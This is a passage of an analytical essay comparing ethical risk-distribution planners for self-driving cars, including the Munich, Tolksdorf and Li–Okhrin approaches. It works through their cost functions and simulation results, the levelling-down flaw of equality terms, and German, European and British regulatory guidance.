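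For example, suppose one path has a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2, and another has a 0.1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. The risks are 0.02 and 0.0005, so the average-risk term strongly favours the second path, while the worst-harm term favours the first. The planner is still coherent, because a weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts. But choosing the weights is then the moral decision, and the four principles can't determine what the weights should be.

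### The Munich simulations

Geisslinger and his colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from several countries. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed third parties to less risk than the selfish planner did, and the difference was especially clear for vulnerable road users. The car's risk was similar under both planners. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the car, because a collision would hurt them more.

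The accidents that occurred in the simulations gave weaker support, because total harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible. The first matters a great deal because, if the planner's risk estimates don't predict who gets hurt, distributing estimated risk more fairly may not protect anyone.

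The test also used only one set of weights, chosen arbitrarily. The weights were all equal, but this does not give the terms equal influence. Suppose one of two road users has a 0.1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, and the other faces no risk. The average risk is 0.00025. With γ at 1, the worst-harm term is 0.5, which is 2,000 times as large. Raising γ to about 12 would make the two terms equal, but a harm of 0.25 would then contribute almost nothing.

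Because the experiment compared complete planners, it does not show which term protected vulnerable road users. The improvement over the selfish planner might come entirely from counting third parties in the average, rather than from the equality or worst-harm terms. A planner with only the average-risk term would have been a useful comparison. The responsibility term played no part, because the other road users followed fixed movements and did not react to the car.

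### When the equality term rewards harm

The equality term can make the planner prefer a path that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose Ann's risk is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.3 on one path, while both face a risk of 0.3 on another. Suppose also that the average and equality terms each have a weight of 1, and that the other terms are the same on both paths.

| | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
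|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second path | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The planner chooses the second path. This is the levelling-down problem again, and it does not depend on having only two people. If the lowest of n risks rises by a small amount d, the average rises by d/n. That risk also moves closer to each of the n − 1 others, so the average difference over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs falls by 2d/n. The total cost changes by

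(w_B − 2w_E) · d/n

The cost therefore falls whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. With equal weights, the planner can lower its cost by raising the risk to anyone in roughly the safest quarter of road users. In a group of ten people with different risks, for instance, slightly raising the risk to any of the three safest lowers the cost.

When a car encounters a pedestrian, the passenger is usually the safer of the two. The equality term can then reward the planner for endangering the passenger without making the pedestrian any safer. The simulations show no obvious sign of this, since the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Other terms, or the lack of a suitable path, may have prevented it. The cap would also block the worst cases if someone set its value.

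A designer can fix the problem by reducing the weight on equality to half the weight on average risk. For any two people, half the sum of their risks plus half the difference equals the larger risk, so the planner then minimises the average, over all pairs, of the larger risk in each pair. This generalised Gini objective gives the safest person a weight of zero. With a slightly smaller equality weight, the safest person's weight also becomes positive, and the planner never gains by raising anyone's risk.

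### Risk from the other driver's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners usually consider risk only from the car's perspective. In their example, an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and can determine that the gap is safe, but the other driver has not seen it coming and may feel in considerable danger.

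They criticise the Munich planner for ignoring such asymmetries. The criticism seems right about uncertainty, because the planner uses only its own predictions. It is less fair about severity, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values for the same collision.

Their planner calculates two risks for each encounter: the other road user's risk to the car, and the car's risk to the other road user. Each is the expected severity of a collision, but the second also depends on how uncertain the other person is about what the car will do. The planner can minimise any of three costs:

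- The egoistic cost is the car's own risk, averaged over its encounters.
- The altruistic cost is the risk to the other road users, averaged in the same way.
- The collective cost is the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

In all three cases the planner also tries to follow its route at a set speed. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran it in 683 scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merging lanes and 65 recordings from an American highway. They repeated the altruistic and collective versions with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

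The collective version reduced the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic version, depending on the level of uncertainty. The car's own risk cost rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass. At a merge, the collective car took a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they could not.

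At the T-junctions, the collective car travelled almost as far as the egoistic car, averaging between 51.7 and 52.0 metres compared with 52.3. The altruistic car, which ignored its passenger, covered as little as 46.4 metres and was at much greater risk itself, yet it did not consistently make others much safer than the collective car did.

The overall percentages depend heavily on one kind of encounter, because four-fifths of the scenarios are handmade T-junctions. The other road users did not react to the car, so the experiments leave out startled drivers who brake or swerve, which are one of the main reasons to care about what drivers expect. The researchers also set the drivers' uncertainty by hand. If a driver is uncertain about a car that will keep its distance, the modelled risk is high even though a collision is unlikely, so a 22% reduction in this measure doesn't mean 22% fewer injuries.

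The collective cost has no equality term, so it never rewards levelling down. It is a plain sum that gives the car and each other road user equal weight, so dividing the same total risk differently among the other road users does not change the cost, even though the paper describes the result as balancing everyone's risk. The experiment supports the value of including third parties in the sum, which an egoistic planner leaves out.

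### A learning agent with one combined limit

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich cost to constrain a reinforcement learning agent. The agent earns rewards for making progress, keeping to a desired speed and driving smoothly. An adjustable penalty of the kind described in the previous section is meant to keep its expected total risk cost below a limit.

The rewards alone would produce a dangerous driver, so safety depends heavily on the constraint. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15. Based on these rewards alone, the agent would rather accept a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian than never arrive, since 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 is positive.

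The ethical version of the cost gives equal weights to average risk, equality and worst harm, and leaves out responsibility. The selfish version counts only the car's own risk. Li and Okhrin trained their agents on 1,300 scenarios from real American traffic recorded by the driverless car company Waymo, and tested them on 75 others. The table shows the results for their full method. The standard agent had no risk cost.

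| Agent | Limit on risk cost | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 ± 0.116 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 ± 0.131 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 ± 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |

At the strictest limit, risk to others was 82% lower with the ethical agent than with the standard agent, and 75% lower with the selfish agent, whose objective left other people out entirely. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the car avoid risk to itself. Avoiding a collision usually protects both parties, so the two objectives conflict less often than discussions of unavoidable crashes might suggest.

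The ethical agent was safer for others than the selfish one at every limit, but the differences are smaller than the spreads in the table. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 75 scenarios, the difference at the strictest limit is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not decisive. The ethical agent was also safer for the car itself at limits of 0.75 and 0.6, but less safe at 1.0.

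Results for simpler versions of the method give another reason for doubt. Li and Okhrin removed either the agent's memory of recent events or a technique that makes it learn more often from rare dangerous moments. In five of the six comparisons between these weaker agents, the ethical cost led to more risk for others than the selfish cost. They attribute such results to ineffective training, which is plausible because the weaker agents also exceeded the cost limit. Still, this means that an ethical cost may not protect others if the agent cannot learn from it.

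The four scenarios the paper describes in detail are more encouraging. In one, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The standard agent tries to overtake and leaves very little room, while the ethical agent stays behind her. In another, the car has priority over a vehicle turning onto the main road. The standard agent collides with it, and the ethical agent gives way. The ethical agent's choices are sensible, but four selected scenarios can't show how often it makes them.

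The risk measure is crude. The program checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap at their predicted positions. If not, it sets the probability of a collision to zero, even if the expected gap is a few centimetres and the prediction is uncertain. For pedestrians and cyclists, the predictions are their recorded future movements with some added noise, and a car on the road would not have those recordings. The figures are useful for comparing agents within the simulator, but 0.071 is not a real probability of injury.

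The constraint also applies to one combined cost, so it does not guarantee any particular person's safety. It has the same flaw as the equality term, because each of the three weights is 3.33. Leaving aside the worst-harm term, Ann and Bob's original risks of 0.1 and 0.3 would cost 1.33 in a single moment, which exceeds a limit of 1.0. Raising Ann's risk to 0.3 reduces the cost to 1.0, so the agent complies. A limit for each road user, as in the constrained objectives of the previous section, could never reward the agent for raising Ann's risk.

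### German, European and British guidance

The planners differ in what they limit and whose risk they adjust.

| | Geisslinger and colleagues | Tolksdorf and colleagues | Li and Okhrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | On each manoeuvre, with no value set | None | On one combined cost |
| Equality term | Yes | No | Yes |
| Responsibility term | Yes, but untested | No | No |
| Extra weight for vulnerable road users | Slight, through responsibility | No | Only in the reward, through a larger collision penalty |

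Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. The rules forbid a car to distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but they forbid people who take part in creating the risks of mobility to sacrifice others who are not involved.

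All three planners comply with the first rule because none uses personal characteristics. Their use of average or total risk also fits the permission to reduce injuries overall. The rule about uninvolved people is harder to satisfy with a weighted sum, because any of the three cost functions could favour swerving towards somebody on the pavement if that greatly reduced the passenger's risk. A cap on the risk to each third party would come closer to the rule, and the Munich planner's design allows for one.

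The commission's report paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023). The Act gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when every option endangers someone's life. It gives no figure for acceptable risk and no weights for dividing risk between passengers and pedestrians, so many different values of w_B, w_E and w_M could comply with it.

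In its 2020 recommendations, a European Commission expert group treats dilemmas about unavoidable crashes as extreme cases of ordinary risk management and holds that no single principle for distributing risk is sufficient. Geisslinger and colleagues present their combination of principles as a way to put this advice into practice. The group also wants vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as other road users. In simulation, the Munich planner moved towards this goal, but vulnerable road users remained at higher risk than the car.

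The European aim of similar protection has the same ambiguity as the equality term. A car could satisfy it by making pedestrians safer or by making passengers less safe. The group surely intended the first, so a designer would do better to increase the weight on pedestrians' risk than to penalise the difference between their risk and the passengers'.

Britain has approached the question through overall safety. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in June 2025. At the time, it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

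Neither British aim specifies who should benefit from the improvement. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise total crashes could shift danger from people in vehicles to vulnerable road users. Suppose human drivers would kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians in a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, which would count as an improvement in road safety, but ten more pedestrians would die. The principles could prevent this by requiring that no group of road users become less safe. A cap like HSE's would also protect individuals who face more danger than the rest of their group.

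Hölzer also argues that a car should brake by default, rather than swerve, when a crash is imminent. This rule is much easier to program and inspect than a set of ethical weights. Braking also tends to leave the danger where it was, whereas swerving can move it to somebody who was safe. Braking can still cause harm, since a driver behind may not stop in time, and sometimes a small swerve into an empty lane would protect everyone. But a braking default deals with the German commission's concern about uninvolved people without requiring the car to calculate whose life to put at risk.
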